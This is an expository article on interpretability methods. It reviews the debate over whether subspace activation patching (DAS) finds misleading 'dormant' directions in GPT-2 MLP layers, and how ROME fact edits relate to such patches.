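- Base: "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to"

The correct answer to both prompts is "Mary". In the source prompt, the position signal is "avoid the second name". Mary is the second name in the base prompt, so patching in this signal steers the name movers towards John. A successful patch therefore makes the model give the wrong name.

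Makelov and colleagues measure success mainly by the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD). Let L be the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, and L_patched the same difference after the patch. Then

FLDD = 1 − L_patched/L

If L falls from 3 to 1.5, FLDD is 50%. At 100% the model gives both names the same logit, above 100% it gives the wrong name the higher logit, and a negative value means the patch increased the right name's lead. They average FLDD over the test prompts and also report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), here the share of patches that switch the model's prediction to the wrong name.

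| Patch, at the last token of layer 8 | FLDD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction (DAS) | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction (DAS) | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction, part the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
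| Residual direction, part they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Gradient direction, part the name movers read | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| Gradient direction, part they ignore | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Patching the whole MLP hidden layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. If the layer as a whole passed on the order of the names, the patch should have reduced that preference. Yet patching one direction within the layer removed almost half of the preference.

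In the row-space test, removing the null-space part of the MLP direction reduces its effect by about 70%, from 46.7% to 13.5%. Makelov and colleagues rescaled the remaining part to length 1, so a shortened vector does not explain the loss. Most of the effect therefore depended on a difference between source and base that the layer's output matrix discards. Because the row-space part still has a 13.5% effect, it is only approximately dormant. Patching along the null-space part alone necessarily has a 0% effect, because the output matrix discards that part.

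The null-space and row-space parts also have roughly equal lengths, about 0.65 and 0.75, as the theory predicts for a misleading direction.

In the residual stream, the corresponding patches have similar effects. Patching the whole stream, the DAS direction, or the part of that direction that the name movers read gives an FLDD between 123% and 141%. The DAS direction has a somewhat larger effect than the whole stream, so patching a part can have more effect than patching the whole even where nobody suspects a dormant pathway. The MLP is unusual because patching its direction works while patching the whole layer has a small effect the other way.

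The two signals that Wang and colleagues found may explain why replacing the entire residual stream changes the answer only 54.8% of the time. John is the repeated name in both source and base, so the patch reverses the position signal but not the token signal, which still steers the name movers away from John. The name movers then receive conflicting signals.

### The MLP's output before and after the patch

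If the MLP direction works through a dormant pathway, the patch should make the layer produce output that it does not normally produce. To check this, Makelov and colleagues projected the MLP's output onto the gradient direction. The projection measures how far the output pushes the name movers towards one name or the other. Without a patch, the projections were only weakly related to the order of the names. After the patch, they clearly separated prompts with the two orders, and in the opposite direction. The patched layer was sending the name movers a strong position signal that it does not send on ordinary prompts.

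They also projected the unpatched hidden activations onto each part of the MLP direction. Projections onto the null-space part distinguished the two name orders much better than projections onto the row-space part, as expected if the row-space part is dormant.

Wu and colleagues object that such plots show only correlations, which cannot support strong claims about causes. They cite an earlier study of GPT-2 XL, in which neurons whose activations correlated strongly with a concept often had little or no effect on the model's behaviour on tasks involving it. The warning is sound, but it only slightly weakens the argument here. Makelov and colleagues use the plot to show that the null-space part correlates with the name order even though it cannot affect the output. Their evidence that the patch's effect depends on this part comes from an intervention, patching with and without it. Comparing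 the MLP's output before and after the patch is also an intervention, although reading the result as a position signal requires that the gradient direction affects the model's output. The FLDD of 111.5% from patching that direction shows that it does.

### A hundred dimensions, and only two names

The MLP may represent the order of the names in more than one dimension, in which case a search for a single direction would find only part of the representation. Makelov and colleagues therefore trained DAS to find 100-dimensional subspaces in the same two places. To test each subspace, they split its 100 basis vectors into their null-space and row-space parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. For the residual stream, they made the split using the query matrix of name mover 9.9.

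| Subspace | FLDD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, 100 dimensions | 62% | 13% |
| MLP, 200 dimensions after splitting | 17% | 2% |
| Residual stream, 100 dimensions | 190% | 89% |
| Residual stream, 200 dimensions after splitting | 200% | 86% |

Patching the larger MLP subspace has much less effect than patching the smaller one it contains, for the same reason that patching h₁ and h₂ together failed in the three-unit network. If the 100 dimensions had held a real representation of the name order, adding more dimensions from the source should not have destroyed the effect, just as it did not in the residual stream.

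Overfitting is another possible explanation, because a search over thousands of dimensions might find a direction that exploits chance features of its training prompts. Makelov and colleagues expected this to happen in every layer if the training set was small enough. They trained DAS in each layer on prompts with one template and only two names, and compared the results with training on the full set. FLDD was much higher on the training prompts than on new ones, but it was high only in layer 8 and its neighbours, where the position signal is present. In some other layers it rose above zero without becoming large. A small training set therefore exaggerates how well a direction works, but in this task it didn't let DAS find an effective direction in every layer.

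The MLP direction in the main experiment worked on unseen names and templates, so overfitting does not explain its effect. A misleading direction can generalize well because the variation it exploits follows regularly from the name order. Such a direction need not depend on what the MLP has learned, since Makelov and colleagues found an even larger effect when they gave the layer random weights.

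### Is an FLDD of 46.7% a success?

Wu and colleagues deny that DAS found anything in the MLP. The patch changed the answer in 4.2% of cases, while the model answers about 91% of the prompts correctly. In their own work on Alpaca, DAS reached an accuracy of around 85%. They interpret the 4% as "a failure to find any relevant structure". If they are right, the DAS result for this layer was accurate rather than misleading.

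They also argue that FLDD can make a negligible change look substantial. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the wrong one 0.495, and the patch lowers the first to 0.5025. The logit difference falls from 0.02 to 0.01, which is an FLDD of 50%, though the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

The arithmetic is correct, but GPT-2 small starts out strongly favouring the right name. Its average logit difference on the test prompts is about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1. An FLDD of 46.7% would reduce the logit difference to about 1.8, or odds of 6 to 1. Counting only the two names, the probability of the right one would fall from 96% to 85%. This is a real drop in confidence, but it would seldom change the model's answer.

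Makelov and colleagues expected the low accuracy because models often spread a signal over several components. In this task, four heads write the position signal and three are its main readers. Patching one contributor may therefore never change the answer, even if that contributor is important. If one component consistently removes half of the logit difference, they argue, three like it would reliably reverse the answer. This assumes that the effects add up, which may not be exactly true. Still, a component that supplies a third of what is needed would score zero if measured by accuracy alone.

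An average FLDD above 100% does not show that a patch makes the wrong name more likely than the right one in most cases, although Makelov and colleagues say it does. In their own table, the gradient direction has an average FLDD of 111.5% but changes the answer only 45.1% of the time. The average can exceed 100% even when most patches fall short, because others overshoot by a wide margin. Neither side mentions this weakness. A researcher needs both the average FLDD and the share of answers changed, or preferably the full distribution of FLDD values.

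### The rerun at seven locations

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model and the same code for generating prompts. They trained DAS on 200 pairs, tested it on an unseen template and reported only accuracy. They searched at seven places in every layer, above the last token, to see where the order of the names first becomes available. Their main results for layer 8 were:

| Place in layer 8 | Accuracy |
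|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | 11% |
| Output of the attention heads | 48% |
| Input to the MLP | 0% |
| Hidden activations of the MLP | 4% |
| Output of the MLP | 0% |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | about 70% |

The two groups therefore agree that the position signal enters the residual stream mostly through the attention heads of layer 8, with a smaller contribution from layer 7, and that the MLP adds almost nothing. The difference of 4 percentage points between the MLP's hidden activations and its output also fits the dormant-pathway account, since W_out removes the null-space variation that such a pathway relies on, but it is too small to prove much.

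Wu and colleagues next ran DAS on each head of layer 8 separately. It found no direction in any single head that changed the answer. Accuracy was 0% for all of them, including 8.6 and 8.10, the two S-inhibition heads in that layer. They then joined the outputs of all the heads into one vector and searched that, leaving out a different head each time. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered accuracy the most, in agreement with Wang and colleagues. Finally, they added the heads back in order of importance. Accuracy was 0% with head 6 alone and less than 20% with heads 6 and 10 together.

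They found a similar pattern in layers 7 and 9. In layer 7, leaving out heads 9 and 3, the other two S-inhibition heads, did the most damage, while leaving out heads 4, 5 or 8 made almost no difference. In layer 9, they looked for the name the model is about to output. Head 9, the strongest name mover, mattered most but scored 0% on its own, and it took up to 11 heads to reach the best accuracy available.

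Wu and colleagues conclude that the model processes the order of the names in a highly distributed way and that all the heads of layer 8 are crucial. This may partly reflect their use of accuracy, which changes only when the heads' combined effect is large enough to change the answer. Several heads that each move the logits by a moderate amount will all score zero alone, and the score will rise as they are combined, whether the signal is spread evenly over twelve heads or concentrated in a few.

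These results also strengthen the case for FLDD. The MLP direction scores 4% on accuracy and head 8.6 scores 0%, although removing head 8.6 shows that it matters. Dismissing the MLP direction for its low accuracy would therefore mean dismissing the S-inhibition heads too. FLDD would register a partial contribution from such a head, but it also gives 46.7% to a direction that works through a dormant pathway, so neither metric distinguishes a genuine partial contributor from a misleading one.

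The same problem may explain an apparent conflict over where the signal is before it reaches the last token. According to Wang and colleagues, it is at the second "John". Replacing the position information written there lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy instead and found almost nothing at any earlier token. A single direction across all 16 earlier tokens in layer 7 reached only 3%, so they infer that the information emerges only in layer 8. But two of the S-inhibition heads are in layer 7. A patch that comes too late for them, or that captures only part of the signal, could change the logits considerably without changing many answers.

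### Why the residual direction is judged sound

Makelov and colleagues present the residual direction as a success for DAS. Its high FLDD and 74.8% accuracy would not be enough to establish that, since the diagonal direction in the three-unit network scored 100%. They base their case on which components write to the direction and which read from it.

The row-space test needs some adaptation for the residual stream. An MLP's hidden layer feeds only into W_out, so its null space is well defined. Many components read the residual stream after layer 8, however, and Makelov and colleagues found no direction that leaves all of them unaffected, so they used the three name movers as a stand-in. Together, these heads' query matrices, which determine what the heads attend to, read 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions. The part of the residual direction that lies in those dimensions has a length of 0.91,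 compared with about 0.5 for a random direction. Removing the rest of the direction lowers FLDD only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

The substitute is imperfect, as the table shows. The part of the residual direction that the name movers do not read still has an FLDD of 13.9%, because other components can read it. Makelov and colleagues suspect that the residual direction outperforms the gradient direction because DAS can also use later heads, such as the backup name movers, while the gradient accounts for only three heads.

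The two directions are nevertheless similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. Identical directions would score 1, and a random pair would typically score about 0.03. This is stronger evidence than another successful patch would be, because the two methods use different information. DAS found its direction using only the model's answers, while the gradient was computed from the name movers' attention, without training on answers. Activations along both directions also clearly separate the two name orders on unpatched prompts.

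Makelov and colleagues measured how much each attention head and each MLP adds to the residual stream along the residual direction. The amount depended on the order of the names only for the S-inhibition heads. On ordinary prompts, the layer-8 MLP does not write the signal along this direction. Patching the MLP direction makes it do so, because W_out maps the MLP direction to something close to the residual direction. The misleading patch therefore pushes the stream in roughly the right direction, but from a layer that does not normally write the signal there. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on only some of the S-inhibition heads, it found similar directions, so the result does not depend on any one head.

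They then moved from the artificial prompts to ordinary web pages in the OpenWebText collection. They selected passages with especially high or low activations along the position direction, then examined the name movers' attention and how removing the direction affected the next word. On the name prompts, the direction is active at words after which a repeated name is likely. The web passages are representative examples rather than a systematic count, so they make it more plausible that the direction has a stable role but don't measure how stable it is.

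### The residual stream as a bottleneck

Makelov and colleagues also give a structural reason for trusting the residual direction. Everything that earlier layers compute at the last token reaches later layers through the residual stream at that token, so a patch there intercepts all of it. A patch in the MLP does not, because the real position signal can bypass the MLP through the residual stream while the patch activates a second pathway. In the ICLR version of the paper, they conclude that a direction in the stream cannot be "causal but dormant", because no earlier component could activate it while avoiding the patch.

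The bottleneck covers only one token position, so later attention heads can still read from other positions in the prompt, as the name movers do when they copy a name. This matters little for the position signal as long as the signal has reached the last token by the end of layer 8, as the S-inhibition heads' role implies.

More seriously, the conclusion is too strong even for a perfect bottleneck. Nothing bypasses the hidden layer of the three-unit network, yet the diagonal patch succeeds there by activating the dormant h₂. A residual stream could in principle also contain one direction that varies with the name order but that no relevant head reads, and another that the heads read but that hardly varies. A patch could then connect the two even if nothing bypassed the stream.

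Any signal that passes through a bottleneck must be somewhere in the activation patched at that point. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching there, which is safer than searching in an MLP that the signal may skip entirely. DAS may still pick the wrong direction at a bottleneck. In GPT-2 small, the evidence that it picked the right one comes from the circuit, where the S-inhibition heads write to the residual direction on ordinary prompts and the name movers read most of it. Researchers could check this only because Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads.

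## Changing a recalled fact in GPT-2 XL

The layer-8 MLP in GPT-2 small was a convenient place to look for a dormant pathway because earlier work had not assigned it a role in handling the names. Factual recall is less clear-cut, since MLP layers probably do help language models store and retrieve facts. Makelov and colleagues studied factual recall in their second demonstration, using the larger GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They found directions that make the model recall the wrong fact. They also used the result to explain why a well-known method for editing facts works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

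### Forty pairs of facts

A fact here has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Eiffel Tower", "is in" and "Paris". Makelov and colleagues took the first 1,000 entries of CounterFact, a dataset of such facts, and kept those that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They then paired facts with the same relation and sampled five pairs from each of the eight relations that had at least five facts, for a total of 40 pairs.

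For each pair and each layer, they used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden activations. With the Colosseum as the source and the Eiffel Tower as the base, the patch should make the model answer "Rome". The patch takes the activation at the last token of the source's subject and applies it at the last token of the base's subject, because earlier researchers had found that models retrieve a fact at that position. Training a full rotation matrix would have taken too much compute in a model of this size, so they adjusted a single vector by gradient descent and rescaled it to length 1 after every step.

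Makelov and colleagues plotted how often three patches changed the answer at each layer. Patching along the DAS direction very often produced the source's answer. Patching along only its row-space part did not, and replacing the layer's whole hidden activation hardly changed the logits. The contrast is sharper than in the name-order task, where the row-space part kept more than a quarter of the effect.

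Replacing a whole layer could also fail because several layers each contribute a little, as the attention heads did in the name-order task. But a small genuine contribution wouldn't explain why patching one direction within the layer has a much larger effect than replacing the whole layer.

They also compared each DAS direction with the difference between the two subjects' activations. The null-space part of the direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with this difference, so it accounts for most of what distinguishes source from base. In the ICLR version, they infer that the row-space part has a similarity of about 0.4 and call that part relatively dormant. However, 0.4 is an upper limit, because the squares of the two similarities cannot sum to more than 1. A row-space part with a similarity that high would also not be very dormant. If the two parts were equally long and both similarities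 were positive, patching along the rescaled row-space part would change the layer's output about 60% as much as the full patch. Since the effect disappeared, the true similarity was probably much lower for most pairs.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

A patch lasts for one run of the model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a way to change a fact permanently, called ROME (rank-one model editing). It changes the output matrix W_out of one MLP layer and needs two vectors. The key k represents the subject, and is typically the average of the layer's hidden activations at the subject's last token over many prompts. The target t is an output for the layer that makes the later layers give the new answer. The edited matrix is

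W'_out = W_out + abᵀ

a = t − W_out k

b = Σ⁻¹k / (kᵀΣ⁻¹k)

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's hidden activations x on ordinary text. It records how strongly the activations vary in each direction, and together with which others.

The matrix abᵀ has rank one, so for any hidden activation x, the edit adds (b·x)a, a multiple of the fixed vector a, to the layer's output. The formula makes b·k equal to 1, so for the subject's key k the layer now outputs W_out k + a, which is t. For other activations, b·x should be as close to zero as possible. Makelov and colleagues prove that ROME's choice of b achieves this in the sense that, among all rank-one edits that map k to t, it adds the least variance to the layer's output if the hidden activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ.

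Whatever W_out contains, some rank-one edit will make it map a given nonzero key to a given target, so the formula works even if the layer never stored the old fact. The edit will change the model's answer if the later layers respond to the target, and it will leave other facts unchanged if the key is distinctive enough.

### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, a variant of activation patching. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens so that the model no longer predicted the right answer, then restored the original activations in one place and measured how much of the answer's probability recovered. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of", and noise lowers this to 0.001. If restoring the activations in a few adjacent MLP layers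 raised it to 0.46, those layers would have a tracing effect of about 0.5, where 1 means full recovery. Averaged over many facts, the effects were largest in fairly early layers, so they edited there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. They traced each fact with a window of five MLP layers and then applied ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. Their measure of success was the rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

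rewrite score = (p_after − p_before)/(1 − p_before)

ROME and a related method normally edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked outside this range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The edits still worked, with ROME's average rewrite score reaching 99% at layer 6, its default, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That exception is natural because ROME acts at the subject's last token, and there are no attention heads after the final layer to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

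At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. When nearly every edit in a layer succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the variance that the choice of layer explains may come from the failures in the last one. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern in less uniform conditions. They tried four editing methods, including two kinds of fine-tuning, on five editing problems. One of their facts is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain:

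| Editing problem | Prompt | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Make a false answer, "Sweden", more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Restore the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy subject | Make "Spain" more likely |

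Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. That largest gain came in fact forcing by fine-tuning, the problem most similar to tracing. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and for scores that measure whether an edit carries over to paraphrases and leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged. The evidence covers two models and short English prompts about simple facts, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

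Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Researchers use tracing to look for where the model's activations carry the fact, while the success of an edit depends on where a change would alter what the model expresses. If so, a successful edit is no extra evidence that a researcher has found where a fact is stored, although many studies had used edits this way. Hase and colleagues do not dismiss tracing, which drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME does work better than at other tokens.

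Hase and colleagues also offer a hypothesis about why edits work in so many layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer might override what other layers have added to the residual stream. They found this puzzling because reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that where information enters the stream matters. They left the question open, and Makelov and colleagues proposed a mechanism.

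### Turning a patch into an edit

Makelov and colleagues prove that every patch along one direction in an MLP's hidden layer has a matching rank-one edit. At the subject's last token, patching along v changes the layer's output by (p_A − p_B)W_out v, where p_A and p_B are again the projections of source and base on v. An edit W_out + abᵀ changes the output on the base activation, act_B, by (b·act_B)a. The two changes are equal if

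a = (p_A − p_B)W_out v

b·act_B = 1

Many vectors b satisfy the second condition. The one that disturbs the model least is ROME's, with act_B as the key.

The three-unit network makes the difference between a patch and an edit easy to see. Its hidden activations are (x, 0, x) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1). Patching from 5 into 1 along h₃ raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5, so a = 4. For b, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse here, because the activations vary along only one line. A footnote in the ICLR version covers this case by using the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions it doesn't discard. The result is b = (1/2, 0, 1/2), and the edited output weights are

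(0, 2, 1) + 4(1/2, 0, 1/2) = (2, 2, 3)

On input x, the edited network returns 2x + 2·0 + 3x = 5x.

| Input | Output when patching from 5 | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |

The patch and the edit agree only on the input 1. A different choice of b would not help, because every hidden activation in this network is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), so any edit that adds 4 on the input 1 must add 4x on the input x. In a language model, different subjects produce activations in different directions, so b can be chosen to make the edit's effect large for one subject and small for the rest.

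Patching along the diagonal direction also raises the output by 4, so it leads to the same edit as patching along h₃. We therefore cannot tell from the edit whether the original patch used the signal-carrying unit or the dormant one. The edit also gives h₁ an output weight of 2, although the original network ignored that unit. Like a misleading patch, an edit can use variation that the layer previously discarded.

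Makelov and colleagues converted the DAS directions for their fact pairs into weight edits and compared these with the patches in GPT-2 XL. The success rates and logit changes were nearly the same, even though an edit, unlike a patch, stays in the weights and acts at every token.

### Turning an edit into a subspace intervention

The reverse is harder. A ROME edit adds (b·x)a to the output, and its vectors can have any length. A patch uses a direction of length 1, which limits how far it can push. Makelov and colleagues found that this limit mattered in practice, so they used a more flexible intervention:

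x → x − (v·x)v

If v has length 1, the intervention is the same as patching from an activation of zero. v can also have other lengths, which make the intervention stronger or weaker. The intervention is always equivalent to a rank-one edit that replaces W_out with W_out − W_out v vᵀ, and the problem is to choose v so that this edit resembles ROME's.

The three-unit network again shows why the vector's length matters. The edit above raised the output from x to 5x, but with a vector of length 1, the intervention can raise it to at most about 2.1x. The longer vector v = (2, −1, 0), which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one, reproduces the edit exactly. On the input 1, v·h is 2, so the hidden activation becomes (1, 0, 1) − 2(2, −1, 0) = (−3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

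For a real edit, Makelov and colleagues require the intervention to write along the same direction as ROME, and then minimize the variance of the difference between the two contributions. The solution has the form

v = αW⁺_out a + u

where W⁺_out is the pseudoinverse of W_out, α is a number and u lies in the null space. The first term is in the row space and makes the intervention write along a. The second has no effect on what the intervention writes, so the method can choose u freely to make v read the same thing from the activation as ROME's b.

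Makelov and colleagues ran ROME on the same fact pairs, using it to replace the object of one fact with the object of the other, and computed v for each edit. In layers 20 to 35, the intervention and ROME had similar rewrite scores and disturbed the layer's output by similar amounts, and v lay close to the line of b. When they removed the null-space part of v, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

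That last figure is less informative than the corresponding test on a patch. The direction in which the edit writes determines the row-space part of v, except for its length, so recognizing the subject has to depend mostly on the null-space part. The row-space part had little chance of succeeding alone. In the three-unit example, the row-space part of v is (0, −0.8, −0.4), and using it by itself lowers the output from 1 to 0.2 instead of raising it to 5. Makelov and colleagues also keep the row-space part at its original length, whereas they rescaled it in the patching experiments. The low scores show that this approximation depends on the null space, but not that ROME itself would fail if it could read only from the row space.

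The similarity between the interventions suggests a plausible explanation for what Hase and colleagues observed. If the residual stream identifies the subject when it enters an MLP layer, the hidden activations will usually identify it too, even if the layer doesn't normally use that information. And if some direction in the residual stream causes later layers to give the new answer, W_out can almost always write along it. A rank-one edit only needs to connect the subject's hidden activations to that direction. The formula for ROME already implies that this is possible, and the experiments show that in a third of GPT-2 XL's layers the edit closely resembles an intervention on a subspace.

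The explanation doesn't identify which layers store a given fact. An edit would succeed whether or not the layer stores the fact, so its success isn't evidence either way. Makelov and colleagues accept that an edit may work through a dormant pathway, since its purpose is to change the model, but they think it is a mistake to infer from a successful edit that the layer stored the fact. They judged the edits only by the rewrite score and the disturbance to the layer, and they note that a fuller test would check other facts that should also change. Studies they cite found that editing one fact often fails to update facts that follow from it.

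### One direction for one pair

Wu and colleagues object to the design of the patching experiment. When the training data consist of one source and one base, the patch only has to produce one particular answer. The direction then matches what they call a "dummy model" that always returns the source's answer, and we learn nothing from this match about how the network recalls facts. They also point out that Makelov and colleagues tested each direction on the pair they had trained it on. A vector with thousands of adjustable entries can easily fit a single pair, so Wu and colleagues expect the directions to fail on other facts.

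The criticism of the method is right, because a direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair of landmarks isn't evidence of a variable for landmark location. The ICLR version of Makelov's paper partly accepts this, saying that the effect seems "strongest when overfitting to a small dataset". The objection doesn't apply to the name-order experiment, which tested its direction on unseen names and sentences.

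The comparison between patches is still valid, however. All three patches had the same source, base and target answer, so replacing the whole MLP activation could also have matched the dummy model, but neither that patch nor the row-space part of the DAS direction did. A dormant pathway explains why success depended on a part of the activation that W_out discards, while overfitting explains only how DAS could find a successful direction so easily.

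The link to ROME also still holds. An edit to the Eiffel Tower's location is supposed to leave the model's recall of other landmarks' locations unchanged, so the appropriate comparison is a direction fitted to one pair. The proof that every patch has a matching edit holds for any direction, however it was found.

The experiment can't establish how often DAS would mislead someone who used it on factual recall as its developers intend. That would require training a subspace on many landmarks and testing it on new ones. The subspace would probably need several dimensions, since there are many more than two cities to represent. If it worked on the new landmarks but lost its effect without its null-space part, the single-pair objection would no longer apply.

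## Whether these subspaces are common, and whether they are illusions

The evidence so far comes from one layer of GPT-2 small and 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading subspaces in many other places, because their argument depends on few properties of the layer. Wu and colleagues agree that such subspaces will be common, but they don't think finding one is a mistake.

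### An MLP between two components

Suppose component A writes a feature to the residual stream and component B reads it several layers later. Every MLP in between is then in the same position as the layer-8 MLP in the name-order task. Researchers have found this arrangement in many circuits, most of which use only a few of a model's components. Makelov and colleagues argue that each MLP between A and B probably contains a direction that changes the model's answer when patched, even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

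Their argument starts from a simplified case in which the feature has two values and a direction r in the residual stream carries it. At every layer between A and B, projections onto r separate inputs by the feature's value, and overwriting the projection has the same effect on the output as changing the feature in the prompt. The direction that carries the order of the names in GPT-2 small roughly fits this description.

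A misleading subspace then needs two directions in the MLP's hidden layer, one that can affect the output and one that varies with the feature. The first is easy to construct. If W_out has full rank, the hidden direction W⁺_out r makes the layer write exactly along r, because

W_out W⁺_out r = r

A matrix has full rank if none of its singular values, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions, is zero. Makelov and colleagues plotted the 100 smallest singular values of W_out for each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, and nearly all were well above zero.

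For the pathway to be dormant, hidden activations must also hardly vary along W⁺_out r with the feature on natural inputs. Makelov and colleagues assume this on the grounds that the MLP isn't part of the computation. The assumption holds if the layer's output doesn't depend on the feature, because two hidden activations that give the same output can differ only within the null space, so every row-space direction is dormant. If the layer does use the feature, as MLP layers may in factual recall, we can't conclude from this argument that the subspace is misleading.

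The existence of the two directions also doesn't determine how strong the patch will be. Let D be the difference between source and base along a null-space direction of length 1. From the formula for mixing a disconnected direction with a dormant one, an equal mixture adds

D / (2|W⁺_out r|)

to the residual stream along r, where |W⁺_out r| is the length of that vector. To reverse the feature completely, this has to match the normal gap between the feature's two values along r. In the version of the three-unit network where h₃ bypasses the MLP, D is 4 and the length is 0.5, so the patch adds 4 and closes the gap exactly. With an output weight of 1 instead of 2, the length would be 1 and the patch would close only half the gap. Makelov and colleagues allow for this by saying that the effect may have a smaller magnitude. Their argument therefore predicts that a suitable direction exists in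 each such layer, while its strength has to be measured.

### Whether the feature survives the nonlinearity

The second direction must lie in the null space and still distinguish the feature's two values. The feature is linearly separable in the residual stream, meaning that a threshold along a single direction can tell its values apart. The input matrix W_in preserves this property because it also has full rank. But applying the nonlinear function GELU to each neuron could in principle mix the two groups of inputs, and so could projecting the result onto the null space.

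Makelov and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text. They ran 1,000 passages of 1,024 tokens through GPT-2 small and recorded each token's activation before GELU, x, and the null-space part of its activation afterwards, z. From each passage they drew 250 sets of four tokens and compared two numbers for each set:

a = (x₁ − x₂)·(x₃ − x₄)

b = (z₁ − z₂)·(z₃ − z₄)

These dot products describe the geometry of the activations, since they depend on the lengths of the differences between tokens and the angles between those differences. If b is always the same positive multiple of a, the two steps preserve the geometry up to scale. A linear regression of b on a explained at least about 80% of the variance in every layer except the first, with an intercept close to zero.

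They also prove that an exact relation of this kind would preserve linear separability. The direction that separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin can be written as a weighted sum of differences between points, so whether it separates them depends only on dot products between differences. If the transformation multiplies all of these dot products by the same positive number, the same weighted sum of the transformed differences separates the transformed points, with the gap multiplied by that number.

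In the model, the relation is only approximate. Tokens from web text differ in many large ways, and a regression can fit those differences well while missing a feature that accounts for a small part of the activation. Makelov and colleagues looked for small signals more directly in a second set of experiments. They picked random directions in the residual stream and trained a linear regression to recover the stream's projection on each one from 2,000 hidden activations of the following MLP. On held-out activations, the regressions explained 71% of the variance on average.

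They then created an artificial binary feature by adding a random direction to the residual stream for some tokens and subtracting it for others. They trained a linear classifier on 1,600 hidden activations to predict whether the direction had been added or subtracted.

| Size of the shift, relative to the residual stream vector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 99.6% |
| 1/100 | 87% |
| 1/1,000 | 83% |
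| 1/10,000 | 69% |

Guessing would give 50%, so even very small signals partly survive GELU. However, the classifiers and regressions in this second set could use the whole hidden activation, including the row space. Only the four-token regression used the null space alone. There is also direct evidence for name order, because projections onto the null-space part of the MLP direction separated the two orders on ordinary prompts.

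### The same search in a random layer

If a misleading direction depends only on where the MLP is, then a layer that has learned nothing should contain one too. Makelov and colleagues tested this in the name-order task. They drew random weights and biases for an MLP, scaled so that its outputs were as large as those of the real MLP in layer 8. Replacing the real layer might have made the model produce nonsense, so they kept it and ran the random layer alongside it. They used DAS to search the random layer's hidden activations for the direction that worked best when patched. For each patch, they computed how much the random layer's output changed and added only this change to the real MLP's output.

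DAS found a direction in the random layer that reduced the model's preference for the right name even more than the direction in the real MLP did. A random layer can't have learned to represent the order of the names. But the residual stream it receives already contains the order, and the layer can write in any direction that the name movers read, so DAS only had to find a direction that connects the two.

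The control shows that a success of this size, at this place in the model, is not evidence that the layer has learned anything about the task. The real MLP may still have learned something, since a layer with a real role would also pass the test. The control covers only one layer and one task, but it is easy to run and more informative than Geiger and colleagues' tests of DAS on entirely random networks. In those networks, nothing before or after the searched layer did the task, whereas here the rest of the model supplied both the signal and the components that respond to it.

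### Illusion or discovery

Makelov and colleagues concede that calling an explanation illusory requires some idea of the true one, and that nobody has a satisfactory general definition of a true mechanistic explanation. They rely instead on several observations. The patch in GPT-2 small loses most of its effect when they remove the part of it that can't affect the output. The subspace exists because of the layer's position and the shape of its matrices, whatever the weights are. If the general argument is right, every MLP between two communicating components has such a subspace. Circuits usually involve few components, so it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task. They conclude only that "at least some" of the subspaces are illusory, which is a weaker claim than readers might expect from the paper's title.

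Wu and colleagues accept the prediction that these subspaces are common, but do not consider them illusions. They call the subspaces "a simple fact about the geometry of representations", because natural activations need not be perpendicular to the null space, and they think interpretability methods should be able to find them. They would regard a well-supported example in a language model as interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

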